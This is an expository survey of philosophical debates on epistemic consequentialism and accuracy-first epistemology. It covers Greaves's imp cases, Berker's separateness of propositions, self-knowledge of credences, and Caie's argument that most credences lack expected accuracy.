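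The causal theory recommends that Emily believe what she sees. Let k be her present credence that the children predicted denial. The probability that a given child will come out is then (1 + k)/2, and her beliefs now will not change it. Her ten credences about the summerhouse therefore have a best expected score of 2.5(1 − k²) whether or not she denies what she sees, and denial only adds a penalty of 1.

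The causal theory's advice can still be unstable. Suppose Emily starts out sure that she will deny what she sees, so that k = 1. According to the theory, she should believe in the visible child and be certain that the other ten are coming. But once she believes in the visible child, she has strong evidence that the children predicted she would be honest and tossed coins. Her ten certainties now have an expected score of about 5, which is worse than the 2.5 she would expect with credences of 0.5.

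Greaves also discussed an epistemic version of a practical case called the Psychopath Button. A man would like to press a button that kills all psychopaths, but he thinks only a psychopath would press it, so pressing looks worse as he becomes more inclined to do it. One remedy is to have the agent recalculate until the option she is about to choose still looks best assuming she will choose it. With this remedy, Emily in the prediction case would end up believing what she sees and giving each of the other propositions credence 0.5.

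Greaves found that a variant of the causal theory handles most of her puzzle cases well. It does not help with the original version of Imps, where denying that the visible child is there causes the others to come outside. She found no epistemic decision theory that agreed with intuition about such cases. She took this to support the view that our intuitive notion of epistemic rationality is fundamentally different from the promotion of epistemic goods, such as accuracy. Her critics have since proposed several ways to avoid this conclusion, either by changing the theory or by distrusting the intuition.

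### Trade-offs between propositions

In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, Berker (2013) raised a closely related objection about full beliefs. He adapted an example from Roderick Firth and Richard Fumerton about an atheist scientist who needs a grant from a religious organisation. The organisation funds only believers, and the scientist is such a bad liar that he could get the grant only by sincerely believing in God. With the grant, he would gain many true beliefs and correct many false ones. If justified beliefs are those that best promote true belief, he would seem to be justified in believing in God.

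Berker thinks this is plainly wrong, because a belief's effect on the truth of the agent's other beliefs is irrelevant to whether it is justified. He calls this the separateness of propositions, after the separateness of persons, which critics say utilitarians ignore when they allow harming one person to benefit others. He thinks we should accept no trade-offs between propositions in epistemology, even though, he says, nearly everyone accepts some trade-offs between people in ethics.

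Emily makes a trade of the kind Berker objects to, giving up accuracy about one proposition to be more accurate about ten. But she gets the ten accurate credences at once, whereas the scientist has to wait for his new beliefs. This matters because the usual rules in accuracy-first epistemology score only the credences an agent has at one time, so they count Emily's ten accurate credences along with her inaccurate one, but not what the scientist will discover later.

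Other theories of this kind also leave out later benefits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* describes Isaac Levi's theory of when scientists should accept a hypothesis, which compares hypotheses by their probability and informativeness. Accepting the worse of two hypotheses might get a scientist onto a valuable research project, but Levi's theory doesn't count this benefit. Leaving out next year's accuracy is harder to justify in a theory that values accuracy. Berker calls such restrictions ad hoc, and Marxen argues that a well-motivated accuracy theory would have to count future credences too, which would bring back the scientist's trade.

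Another of Berker's examples is meant to be a problem even for views that count only present beliefs and ignore causal effects. A man has poor judgement about the outside world but almost perfect introspection. By pulling petals off a daisy, he comes to believe that a woman loves him. At the same moment he forms true beliefs about having this belief and how he got it, true beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. If each belief leads to n beliefs at the next level, three levels give him n + n² + n³ true beliefs, or 155 when n is 5. On the view of introspection that Berker favours, a belief about a belief partly consists of the belief it is about, so the bad belief is part of the true ones and not merely their cause.

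An obvious reply is that the man could have had just as many true beliefs about a more sensible belief. Berker credits this point to Anil Gupta and answers it by stipulating that only the belief that she loves him sets off the series. The man's psychology then plays the same role as the imps.

The example also depends on whether we sum or average inaccuracy. A summed Brier score doesn't reward new opinions, because 155 perfectly accurate credences add 0 to the total and the bad credence is still just as inaccurate. An average score does reward them. If there is an even chance that the woman loves him, certainty that she does has an expected inaccuracy of 0.5, but averaged over 156 beliefs this is only about 0.003. A credence of 0.5 with no beliefs about it would score 0.25. So the introspector is a problem for theories that reward each true belief or average over however many beliefs the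 agent has, but much less of a problem for theories that use a summed score.

A common defence is to evaluate methods of forming beliefs before evaluating the beliefs, as *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* proposes. *A Defence of Epistemic Consequentialism* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn 2014) defends reliabilism this way. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes directly from a process whose direct products tend to be true. Believing in God to get a grant is not a reliable way to find out whether God exists, and what the scientist later learns about chemistry or biology comes from other processes. Emily's denial would fail the same test. But in Greaves's theories, the choice between whole sets of credences depends on their total accuracy, so this defence would be available only if the theories were changed to evaluate something else.

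### Self-fulfilling beliefs without a trade-off

A belief can also go against the evidence and make itself true without affecting any other belief. Berker's *The Rejection of Epistemic Consequentialism* (2013) describes Jane, who has a serious illness. She has a 90% chance of recovering if she believes she will and a 10% chance if she doesn't, but she doesn't know about this effect. Berker denies that the effect justifies her belief.

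Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn reply that if wishful thinking leads Jane to believe she will recover, reliabilism agrees with Berker that her belief is unjustified, because wishful thinking is generally unreliable. If she somehow has a process devoted to beliefs about her own recovery, they accept that the belief is justified. They compare her to a judge who believes that a defendant will be sentenced and who will pass the sentence himself. Unlike Jane, the judge knows why his belief will come true, but they think whether justification requires such knowledge is a separate question from whether justification depends on promoting truth.

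Jane's case is also closer to Leap than it first appears. Suppose that believing she will recover means having a credence of 0.9, and not believing it means having a credence of 0.1. Each credence matches the chance it produces, and each has an expected Brier score of 0.09. Accuracy therefore gives her no reason to prefer one of these credences to the other, even if she learns about the effect. While she doesn't know about it, a rule based on her own expectations just requires her to follow her doctors.

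Marxen gives cases in which the agent knows about the effect and the evidence supports a particular credence. Friedrich knows from his records that about 40% of his workdays are terrible, and that whenever he is certain a day will be terrible, the thought depresses him and the day is terrible. Being certain of a good day is much less reliable, since the day still has a significant chance of being terrible. A credence of 0.4 has an expected inaccuracy score of 0.24, while certainty that the day will be terrible has a score of 0. Under the consequentialist rule, Friedrich should therefore be certain of something that his evidence makes less likely than not.

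In another of Marxen's examples, a student called Sony will do badly in a mathematics course if he becomes too pessimistic to prepare for it, and his record suggests a 50% chance of that. Marxen says Sony should have a credence of 0.5 in doing badly, but that accuracy would favour certainty that he will. But if Sony could make himself confident of doing well and stay that way, he would prepare, and this belief would be very accurate too. That makes his position more like Bob's, where high and low credences can both be very accurate. Friedrich's case avoids this because optimism doesn't protect him.

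Friedrich gives up no accuracy on any other question, so the separateness of propositions cannot explain what is wrong with his certainty. Marxen blames the more basic assumption that rational belief is a means of acquiring accuracy. He also argues that these cases are too common to dismiss as bizarre, as several of Greaves's critics do with Imps. He admits that people rarely become certain in such situations, and most of his examples require certainty, but they require very little else. For example, someone who isn't sure whether he will use his new toothbrush again could become certain that he won't, throw it away, and be right.

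## What accuracy requires of beliefs about one's own credences

Friedrich's certainty causes a terrible day by depressing him, but a more cheerful man could hold the same belief without having a terrible day. The truth of beliefs about one's own credences depends on the believer more directly. If Annie's credence that it will rain is 0.7, that alone makes it true that she has this credence and false that she has any other. An agent is transparent if she is certain of her own credences and right about them. Carr shows in *A modesty proposal* (2019) that whether accuracy requires transparency depends on which rule we use to score credences.

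### Two levels of credence

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose Annie has credence 0.7 in p, the proposition that it will rain tomorrow, which her beliefs do not affect. She also has a credence in B:

(B) Annie's credence in p is at least 0.5.

B is true, but suppose her credence in it is only 0.1. She is then fairly sure, mistakenly, that she doubts it will rain.

Under the non-consequentialist rule, Annie judges every possible credence in B while holding the probability of B at her present credence, 0.1. The expected Brier score of a credence y is then 0.1(1 − y)² + 0.9y². This is 0.09 for her own credence and 0.90 for certainty that B is true, so she expects the correct credence to be much less accurate than her mistaken one. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, any other credence in B would also have the best expected score if she held it. Since B is true,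 her actual score on B is 0.81.

Dominance doesn't rule out the mistake either. Its non-consequentialist version also compares scores at worlds where B is false, and certainty in B scores worse there than a credence of 0.1. Annie's two credences are coherent over the four combinations of p and B, so no rival pair of credences dominates them.

Under the consequentialist rule, only the score Annie would actually get matters. If she keeps her credence of 0.7 in p, B is true and her best credence in it is 1. Carr explains that, in general, a true description of an agent's credences is true at every world where she adopts them, so she loses accuracy if she is less than certain of it. But Annie could score perfectly on B with any credence in p, as long as she described that credence correctly. The last column of the table assumes that the chance of rain is 0.7.

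| Credence in p | Credence in B | B is | Score on B | Expected score on p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | true | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 1 | true | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 1 | true | 0 | 0.294 |
| 0.2 | 0 | false | 0 | 0.46 |

One rule therefore allows a false self-description. Under the other, a perfect score on B doesn't show whether Annie's opinion about the weather is accurate. Only the score on p distinguishes the last three rows.

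The consequentialist rule can also lead Annie to change the wrong credence. Suppose she can't shift her credence of 0.1 in B, perhaps because she has always thought of herself as someone who expects sunshine. If she lowers her credence in p to 0.49, B becomes false and her score on it falls from 0.81 to 0.01, while her expected score on p rises only from 0.21 to 0.254. She improves her total by changing her credence about the rain to fit a mistaken belief about herself, which is the same kind of trade-off Emily made in the garden.

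### How self-descriptions dilute an average

Perfect scores on self-descriptions are easy to get, so they can distort an average. Suppose Annie has a credence of 0.7 in p, the proposition that it will rain, and it doesn't rain. That credence scores 0.49. Now suppose she also has nine opinions about that credence, all certain and correct: that it is at least 0.1, at least 0.2, and so on up to 0.7, and that it is at most 0.8 and at most 0.9. Her total is still 0.49, but her mean score falls to 0.049.

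Bob had a credence of 0.3 in rain and no opinions about his own credences. His mean score is 0.09, so he looks less accurate than Annie even though he was closer to the truth about rain. If Bob adds nine correct self-descriptions, his mean drops to 0.009 and he overtakes Annie, but he leads by only 0.04, compared with 0.40 on rain alone.

The same effect occurs in Berker's example of the introspector with the daisy, but it doesn't depend on the introspector's unusual psychology. These calculations are only illustrations, but averaging a single score with n perfect scores always divides it by n + 1. Scoring p separately from the self-descriptions avoids the problem.

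### The betting argument for transparency

The two rules give different verdicts on Annie's false self-description, so it would help to know whether rationality forbids it for some other reason. In *Epistemic Self-Respect*, Christensen (2007) divides transparency into two conditions. Confidence requires the agent to be certain, for any proposition she has an opinion about and any number n, either that her credence in it is n or that it isn't. Accuracy requires those certainties to be correct.

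Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, argues that a rational agent can fail both conditions. Following Frank Ramsey, she treats a credence as a disposition to act, roughly a readiness to take risks on a proposition. People can be wrong about their dispositions. In hiring experiments, for example, people who would sincerely deny any bias favor one CV over another when the two differ only in the racial associations of the name. We could test someone's knowledge of her credence in p by having her bet on how she will bet on p. We would make the prize for being right about p much larger, to discourage her from faking her bet on p to win the other bet.

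The usual argument for transparency comes from Soshichi Uchii, who claimed in 1973 that an agent without it will accept bets she is sure to lose. Annie's credence in B is 0.1, so she will sell a ticket for £0.10 that pays £1 if B is true. Her credence in p makes B true, so she is sure to lose £0.90. If she were instead certain of a false description of her credences, she would pay £1 for a ticket worth nothing.

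Roush replies with the example of a coin that has already landed heads under a cup. Someone who sells a £1 ticket on heads for £0.10 is also bound to lose £0.90, but she is merely ignorant of how the coin landed. A betting argument is supposed to show that the agent loses in every possible world, and Annie's credence in p is a contingent fact, like the position of the coin. Uchii's argument works only if we ignore the worlds where that credence is different. A standard reason for holding an agent's credences fixed is that they determine the odds she accepts. But the odds Annie accepts on B depend on her credence in B, so Roush holds that credence fixed and lets her credence in p vary. In worlds where her credence in p is below 0.5, Annie keeps the £0.10.

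This dispute parallels the one about accuracy. Uchii, like the consequentialist rule, counts only worlds where Annie has her actual credences, and he too concludes that she must be transparent. Roush counts a wider set of worlds and reaches a more tolerant conclusion. Her reply seems right about what incoherence is, but it doesn't make Annie's mistake harmless, and Roush agrees that the mistake is a failure of knowledge.

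Roush also argues that uncertainty about one's beliefs can be useful. Someone who is certain that she is unbiased will take no precautions when hiring, whereas someone who is unsure might remove the names from the applications. Roush's illustration adds the value of a good hire to the value of being right about oneself. By this measure, certainty is worth 4 to an unbiased person and −3 to a biased one, while uncertainty is worth 1 and 3 respectively. Uncertainty avoids the worst outcome, provided the precautions work and aren't too burdensome. However, these are practical benefits rather than gains in accuracy.

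### Self-respect

Another argument for transparency starts from a principle that Christensen calls Self-Respect. Where P(A) is the agent's credence in A:

P(A, given that P(A) = n) = n

An agent's credence in A should be n on the supposition that her credence in A is n. This principle is meant to stop her from regarding her present credences as too high or too low. It follows from coherence and transparency, because if she is certain, and right, that her credence in A is n, then supposing so changes nothing.

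Self-Respect is weaker than transparency but still rules out mistakes as large as Annie's. If she is coherent and obeys it, her credence in p must equal the average of the credences she thinks she might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Since her credence in B is 0.1, she is 0.9 confident that her credence in p is below 0.5. The average is therefore less than 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. For her credence in p to be 0.7, her credence in B would have to be above 0.4.

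Christensen thinks rationality sometimes requires people to violate the principle. Suppose reputable psychologists tell him that, like most people from his culture, he probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. He should give their claim some weight. But supposing he has that credence, the chance that he is the Messiah is less than one in a million, because millions of other people have the same credence about themselves.

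Christensen rejects the reply that an ideal agent would know her own mind and so never be in this position. He argues that even an agent with flawless introspection would need evidence that it was flawless, and no evidence could justify complete certainty about that. He adds that this undermines the most natural ways of making accuracy about one's own beliefs a rational requirement, because the most accurate credence in a truth is always 1. If he is right, the consequentialist rule requires Annie to be irrationally confident about B.

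Christensen does accept a moderate version of Self-Respect. Suppose he has credence 0.8 that tomorrow will be sunny, is 90% sure that he has this credence, and has a credence of only 0.6 in sun conditional on having it. Coherence then requires his credence in sun to be between 0.54 and 0.64, so he is incoherent. The better an agent knows her own credences, the closer coherence brings her to Self-Respect. Coherence would also require Christensen to respect his wife's credences in this way if they were close to his and he knew them well, so he doesn't think self-respect is a special duty to oneself. *Self-Respect Regained*, a 2011 reply, defends the original principle or a slightly weaker one, partly because violating it resembles asserting "It's raining, but I believe it isn't".

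Roush proposes a different principle for people who may be wrong about themselves. An agent who merely supposes that she has some particular credence in A should keep the credence in A she actually has. For example, if Annie's credence in p is 0.7, it should stay at 0.7 when she supposes that it is 0.4. This lets her be coherent even if she is certain that her credence is 0.4, which Self-Respect would not. The principle applies only when the agent has no other beliefs about probabilities that make her credence relevant to A, and this condition excludes sentences like (∗). Roush accepts that coherence will then permit someone to be confident of p and also confident that she is not confident of p. She thinks something else must explain what is wrong with that combination.

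Some self-knowledge is still useful for correcting mistakes. In *Second Guessing*, Roush describes an eyewitness who is 95% sure that John is the murderer and then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. On Roush's account, the witness should lower her credence to match how often people that confident are right. To find that rate, she needs to know roughly how confident she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* uses this point to argue against simply dropping the requirement of self-knowledge.

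Perfect self-knowledge has its own drawback, though. Suppose an agent is coherent, has a credence above 0.99 in A, and knows it. Her credence in not-A is then below 0.01, so she cannot be even 5% confident that she is wrong about A despite being so sure. The encyclopedia concludes that this approach makes even modest self-doubt irrational, and so leaves unclear how such doubt could give anyone a reason to revise a belief.

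### Acting without knowing one's credences

Nobody can tell by introspection whether her credence is 0.523924357 or 0.523924358. In *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein take this kind of ignorance for granted and ask how people should act given it. Suppose a woman has credence 0.5 that it will rain, but is only 50% sure that she has this credence. She is offered a bet that pays her $2 if she doesn't have it and loses her $1 if she does. Given her uncertainty, the bet has an expected value of $0.50, so standard decision theory recommends it, even though she will lose $1 because she does have credence 0.5.

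Isaacs and Levinstein blame the decision rule and, like Roush, don't conclude that the woman's uncertainty is irrational. Her credence in rain is an input to any decision theory, so a theory can use the fact that she has it even if she doesn't know that she does. Their "self-confident" theories evaluate options using her credences conditional on her having the credences, preferences and available acts that she actually has. Under such a theory, she should refuse the bet.

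They also describe offers that cost an agent who is uncertain of her own credences money in every world, including those where her credences are different. Suppose her credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and whichever it is, she thinks the two are equally likely and unrelated to the weather. Two tickets are on sale for $0.25 each. One pays $1 if it rains and her credence is 0.4, and the other pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is 0.6.

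| Her actual credence in rain | Value of "rain, and credence 0.4" | Value of "dry, and credence 0.6" | What she buys | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | $0.30 | $0.20 | first ticket | loses $0.25 |
| 0.4 | $0.20 | $0.30 | second ticket | loses $0.25 |

This woman always buys the ticket that her own credence has made worthless. In the usual betting argument, the agent accepts the same bets in every world, but her purchases vary with her credence. Her credence in rain stays the same whatever credence she supposes she has, as Roush's principle recommends, so following that principle does not protect her from these offers. A self-confident theory does, because the ticket she is tempted to buy is worth nothing conditional on her actual credence.

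Isaacs and Levinstein also appeal to accuracy. By any standard measure, an agent must expect her credences conditional on true information to be at least as accurate as her present ones. Annie, for example, expects an inaccuracy score of 0.09 if she keeps her credence of 0.1 in B, and a score of 0 from a plan that would make her certain of whichever is true, B or its negation. So even by the non-consequentialist calculation, she expects transparency to make her more accurate. She doesn't know which of the two it would make her certain of, and if she had to guess, she would guess wrong.

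The main objection to self-confident theories is that nobody could knowingly follow them. An agent who did would stake her life for a nickel on having exactly the credences she in fact has, while fully expecting to die. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that standard theories give no better guidance, since someone unsure of her credence in rain can't work out which bets on rain they recommend. Even so, self-confidence seems more plausible as a standard for judging choices or designing an agent than as advice to a person making a choice.

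### Doubting one's own rationality

An agent can know what her credences are and still wonder whether she ought to have them. In an example of Carr's, a woman has credence 0.5 in a hypothesis and knows that she does. A reliable friend tells her that her tea almost certainly contained a drug that makes people's credences too high or too low for their evidence. The tea contained no such drug and her credence is rational, but she has no way of knowing this. Carr thinks she should doubt whether her credence is rational, and asks whether accuracy-first epistemology can permit such doubt.

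The usual framework leaves little room for doubt about one's own credences. Carr assumes that an ideally rational agent knows how to measure accuracy and which decision rule is correct. Such an agent can work out which credences to start with and how to update them, so she cannot rationally doubt either. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, describes a related case in which someone proves a theorem and then learns that he has probably taken a drug that causes errors in reasoning. It seems he should become less sure of the theorem, but the theorem is true in every possible world. A credence of 0.9 in it therefore has a squared error of 0.01 in every world, and is dominated by certainty, which has an error of 0.

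The agent might still be unsure what her evidence is. Carr uses Timothy Williamson's example of an unmarked clock whose minute hand moves in one-minute steps. Someone who looks at it can tell the time only to within a minute. At 4:21, her evidence is that it is 4:20, 4:21 or 4:22. If she started with no opinion about the time, it seems she should now give each of these a credence of 1/3. She should also be 2/3 confident that her evidence is something else, because at 4:20 or 4:22 she would have had different evidence.

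Greaves and Wallace's argument for conditionalization gives a different answer here. They allowed any plan that gives the same response whenever the agent has the same total evidence. On this clock, each minute produces its own total evidence, so the plan "be certain that it is 4:21 when your evidence is 4:20 to 4:22" is allowed. Its expected score is a perfect 0, compared with 0.667 for spreading credence over the three minutes. The most accurate plan therefore makes her certain of the exact minute, although she cannot see which minute it is. Carr credits the general result to Miriam Schoenfield.

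Carr thinks this happens because Greaves and Wallace combine the two rules. They assess credences at worlds where the agent doesn't have them, but they tie the evidence that guides her update to the evidence she has at each world. Carr instead treats these two bodies of evidence as independent. The possibilities are then pairs of a world and a piece of evidence, and the plan with the best expected accuracy can give each of the three minutes a credence of 1/3. If the agent later learns her credences by introspection, she can be certain of them and still doubt that they fit her evidence.

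This changes how she learns in other cases. Suppose four worlds are equally likely, one possible piece of evidence rules out only the fourth, and another rules out only the first. Conditionalizing on the first piece gives 1/3 to each remaining world. In Carr's framework, if the agent initially divides her credence in each of the two middle worlds equally between the two pieces of evidence, she ends up with credence 1/2 in the first world and 1/4 in each of the middle two. Carr notes that some philosophers favour this kind of departure from conditionalization for independent reasons when an agent may not know what her evidence is.

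Carr's framework permits doubt about one's evidence but doesn't require it, and some ways of filling in its details would forbid it again. The framework also doesn't accommodate doubt about one's initial credences or way of updating. Carr suggests that accuracy-first epistemology may be unable to allow those doubts, and that this might be a reason to reject it.

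## Why most possible credences may have no expected accuracy

Bob knows that his chance of clearing the chasm equals his credence that he will, and Annie can work out from the wording of (∗) how its truth depends on her credence in it. The consequentialist rule needs this kind of information, but most people have never considered how the truth of what they believe might depend on their credence in it. In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie argues that they usually couldn't supply everything the rule needs even if they tried, so most of the credences they might adopt have no expected accuracy. If he is right, the rule is trivial in ordinary cases as well as in odd ones like Leap.

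### What the agent needs to know

Caie states the rule using causal decision theory. The agent asks, for each credence function she might adopt, what her accuracy score would be if she adopted it. A dependence hypothesis answers this question for every function by combining statements of the form "if she adopted these credences, her score would be such-and-such", one for each function.

Caie calculates an expected score over the most specific propositions the agent has opinions about. The expected score exists only if every such proposition to which the agent gives nonzero credence determines what the score would be.

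In his example, Rain, the agent's only opinions are about whether it will rain at a certain time, so she distinguishes two possibilities. Suppose she is 0.9 confident of rain and is considering credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain. This pair has a Brier score of 0.18 if it rains and 0.98 if it doesn't. The obvious way to calculate its expected score is 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.26.

But this calculation assumes that adopting the new credences wouldn't change the weather. The possibility that it will rain includes ordinary worlds, where her credences make no difference, and odd ones, where it will rain but wouldn't if she adopted a credence of 0.7. The pair would score 0.18 in the ordinary worlds and 0.98 in the odd ones. Her only opinions are about rain, so she has no opinion about which kind of world she is in, and there is no single score to multiply by 0.9. The same is true of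 the possibility that it stays dry, so the expected score is undefined.

A pair of equal credences in rain and no rain has an expected score, because its score is the same whether or not it rains. Infinitely many other pairs have no expected score, including every coherent pair except 0.5 and 0.5. The non-consequentialist rule avoids this difficulty because it requires only her credence of 0.9 in rain.

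### The counting argument

The agent in Rain could try to form the missing opinions, but she would need a great many. Suppose she wants expected scores for ten pairs of credences, and each pair might get either of two scores. Each possibility she distinguishes would have to specify all ten scores, which can turn out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. For twenty pairs, there are more than a million ways. So even if she distinguishes a million possibilities and gives each some credence, she can have expected scores for at most 19 such pairs, and there are infinitely many pairs.

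New opinions also give her more credence functions to assess. If she forms a view about whether it would rain if she had a credence of 0.7, a full description of her credences must include that view. She must then assess how accurate each of these larger sets of credences would be.

Caie's general argument also covers agents with infinitely many opinions. It has three premises, which he thinks hold in all but unusual cases:

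- Bifurcation: infinitely many of the credence functions the agent might adopt could each result in at least two different scores, and there are at least as many of these functions as there are propositions she has opinions about.
- Value Recombination: take a set of claims about what score would result from various credence functions, with at most one claim for each function. If reasoning alone cannot rule out any of these claims, it cannot rule out that all of them are true together.
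- Exponentiation: if k credence functions could each result in at least two scores, there are at least 2ᵏ dependence hypotheses about them.

Bifurcation is plausible because people usually have an opinion about something, such as rain, whose truth doesn't follow logically from their credences. Exponentiation follows from Value Recombination because if each of the k functions has two possible scores, and every combination is possible, there are 2ᵏ combinations.

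So for infinitely many credence functions, at least one of the agent's possibilities leaves the score open. Suppose this were true of only finitely many of the functions in Bifurcation, and let k be the number of remaining functions. Removing finitely many things from an infinite set doesn't change its size, so we also started with k functions. The agent's possibilities settle the scores of all k remaining functions, so by Exponentiation she must distinguish at least 2ᵏ possibilities. But by Bifurcation she has opinions about no more than k propositions, and 2ᵏ is larger than k even when k is infinite.

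Caie accepts that Value Recombination could fail if an agent's opinions were extremely fine-grained, because there might not be enough possible worlds for all the combinations. He doesn't expect any actual person's opinions to be that detailed.

### Two ways to have expected scores

An agent can still have expected scores if she gives no credence to the possibilities that don't determine a score. Suppose the agent in Rain also has an opinion about independence, the proposition that her credences wouldn't affect the truth of anything she has opinions about. If she is certain of independence, she gives credence to only two possibilities, rain with independence and dry weather with independence. Each determines how accurate any credence in rain would be, so the figure of 0.26 is correct after all.

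She has then ruled out infinitely many dependence hypotheses, and Caie's conclusion doesn't cover agents who have done this. Her certainty serves the same purpose as the independence premise in the standard accuracy arguments, but it is now one of her own beliefs. Caie thinks rationality can't require people to start with this certainty, because nobody should have to start out certain that a possibility is false if reasoning alone can't exclude it. We would hardly call someone irrational for being certain that her opinions don't affect the weather, but Caie only needs the claim that a rational person may be less than certain. Even a credence of 0.999 in independence leaves the expected scores undefined.

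The other exception is (∗). If Annie has opinions only about (∗) and its negation, each pair of credences has only one possible score, so there is only one dependence hypothesis, and she can discover it by reasoning alone. Once she also has an opinion about rain, infinitely many of her options could have more than one score, and the problem returns. So the consequentialist rule gives Annie a definite verdict when she considers only the sentence that makes incoherence look rational and its negation, but it may give no verdict to an ordinary person with opinions about the weather.

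### From missing scores to triviality

The core of the consequentialist view is that if some credences have the best expected score, the agent may adopt any of those and no others. This principle doesn't cover cases where some credences have no expected score. One could extend it by forbidding those credences and requiring the best of the rest. But in Rain the best of the rest is 0.5 and 0.5, so the agent would have to be undecided about rain however strong her evidence for it was.

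Caie objects to this extension more generally because he thinks an option's status should depend on how it compares with the others. If one option has an expected score and another does not, neither can be compared with the other, so the failed comparison is no reason to forbid only the option without an expected score.

Caie then considers filling in the missing scores in every possible way. A strict rule would permit an option only if it is permissible on every way of filling the gaps. Suppose just one option has no expected score, and each of the others has a better alternative with an expected score. If we give that option a good enough score, it is the best and the agent must take it. If we give it a worse score, every option has a better alternative, as when someone can have whatever sum of money they name. Caie argues that every option is then permissible, because the options are alike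 in this respect and an agent who has made no mistake must have something she may do. So only the option with no expected score is permissible on every filling, and the strict rule would require the agent to take the one option about which she has no view. He considers this absurd.

The lenient rule permits an option if at least one way of filling in the missing scores makes it permissible. When infinitely many scores are missing, we can always fill them in so that every option has a better alternative, and the lenient rule then permits every credence function. Caie thinks this rule is the only reasonable way to draw distinctions when scores are missing. Anyone who rejects it should say that a missing score prevents all distinctions, so that the options are all permissible, all impermissible, or all without any status.

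Caie finds each of these results unacceptable. He imagines someone who starts with rational credences that leave the dependence hypotheses open and keeps them for a while. If all credences are then permissible, she may switch to any others, however bizarre. If none are, she can't have permissible credences, even though she has done nothing wrong. If none has a status, we can't assess what she believes next, even though her credences were rational until then. A consequentialist might accept one of these results in Rain, perhaps by saying that a rational person must form views about how accurate her own credences would be. Caie replies that this would be persuasive only if the theory drew sensible distinctions in enough other cases, and the counting argument is meant to show that it doesn't.

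### Weak points

The step from missing scores to triviality is the most doubtful part of the argument. In Rain, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 score 0.52 whatever happens, and credences of 0.5 and 0.5 always score 0.50. The agent can see that the second pair is better without any opinion about how the weather depends on her credences. Yet under Caie's conclusion, the two pairs have the same status because other pairs have no scores.

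A different rule would forbid an option whenever one particular alternative is better on every way of filling the gaps. This rule forbids credences of 0.6 and 0.6. Caie excludes such rules by requiring an option's status to depend only on the status it would have on each way of filling the gaps. He gives little argument for this requirement.

The new rule is more useful if we also limit the numbers that can fill the gaps. Caie allows any number, but a pair of credences in rain and no rain can't score below 0 or above 2. Suppose an agent is 0.999 sure of independence and, assuming independence, 0.7 confident of rain. If we count only her score on rain, credences of 0.7 and 0.3 have an expected score between 0.4198 and 0.4206, depending on how we fill the remaining 0.001. Certainty that it will stay dry has an expected score between 1.3986 and 1.4006, so the rule forbids it. The only coherent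 pairs the rule permits have a credence in rain between roughly 0.68 and 0.72.

This answers much of Caie's objection for people who are nearly certain that their beliefs don't affect the weather. It answers less of it for the original agent in Rain, who has no opinion about independence. For her, the rule forbids some incoherent pairs but permits every coherent one, whatever her evidence about rain.

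Caie's use of counterfactuals is less of a weakness. In his dependence hypotheses, he makes the controversial assumption that there is always a fact about which score would result from adopting given credences. Suppose Bob would have a 30% chance of landing his jump if he had a credence of 0.3, but he never has that credence. Then there may be no fact about whether he would have landed it. David Lewis rejected the general principle behind the assumption, and Robert Stalnaker accepted it. Caie is inclined to accept it but says his main points don't depend on it. That seems right, because replacing each definite outcome with a chance of rain would give us more hypotheses to consider.

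An evidential theory avoids counterfactuals by using the probability of rain given that the agent has a credence of 0.7 in it. But the agent in Rain has no opinions about her own credences either. Giving her some wouldn't solve the problem. There are always more credence functions over a set of propositions than propositions in the set, so she can't have an opinion about each credence function she might adopt.

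One could also object that Value Recombination allows absurd hypotheses, such as that it would rain if her credence were 0.70 or 0.72 but not if it were 0.71. She could instead assume that small changes in her credence could make only small differences to the chance of rain. But that assumption would rule out infinitely many hypotheses, so this is a version of the exception Caie already allows.

Published discussion of the argument has been brief. Sylvan, in *Critical Notice of Epistemic Consequentialism*, calls it an important advance because it doesn't depend on intuitions about particular cases, but adds that earlier critics had already found the same kind of conflict with common sense. Marxen points out that his own objection is different, since Friedrich's case would be a problem even if every credence had an expected score.

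In a review of the book containing Caie's 2018 paper, Brian Talbot suspects that the principle of the irrelevance of impossible utilities might solve the problem, but he doesn't develop the suggestion. As its name indicates, the principle is to ignore scores an agent could not get, which might help with (∗). It is harder to see how it would help in Rain, where a credence of 0.7 could get either of its scores and the agent has no view about which it will get.

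### Opinions an agent doesn't have

Expected values can also be undefined because an agent can't think of some of the relevant possibilities. Carr's *Epistemic Expansions* starts from a problem the philosopher L. A. Paul raised about choices such as whether to have a child. Someone who has never had a child may be unable to conceive of what it would be like, so she has no credences about some of the outcomes, and the expected value of the choice is undefined. The expected value of a choice that would give her new concepts, and with them new credences, can be undefined for the same reason.

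Carr nevertheless thinks it is at least sometimes irrational to abandon an opinion without new evidence, so we must be able to compare credence functions that cover different propositions. This requires a way to score a missing opinion, and Carr considers four.

Suppose someone has credence 0.8 in a truth A and 0.2 in its negation, and then forms credence 0.6 in another truth, B, and 0.4 in its negation. In the table, the accuracy of a credence is 1 minus its Brier score, so higher is better in the third row and lower is better in the others.

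| How to score the whole set | Before she has a view about B | After | Effect of the new view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add up inaccuracy | 0.08 | 0.40 | worse |
| Average inaccuracy | 0.04 | 0.10 | worse |
| Add up accuracy | 1.92 | 3.60 | better |
| Add up inaccuracy, counting missing opinions as 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.40 | better |

Carr rejects the first two methods because they would favour giving up every opinion that falls short of certainty. Adding up accuracy has the opposite effect, making even certainty in both B and its negation better than having no view about B. The last method treats a missing opinion like a neutral one, so a new opinion improves the score if it is closer to the truth than neutrality and worsens it otherwise. However, there may be no objective way to decide which credences are neutral, because that depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

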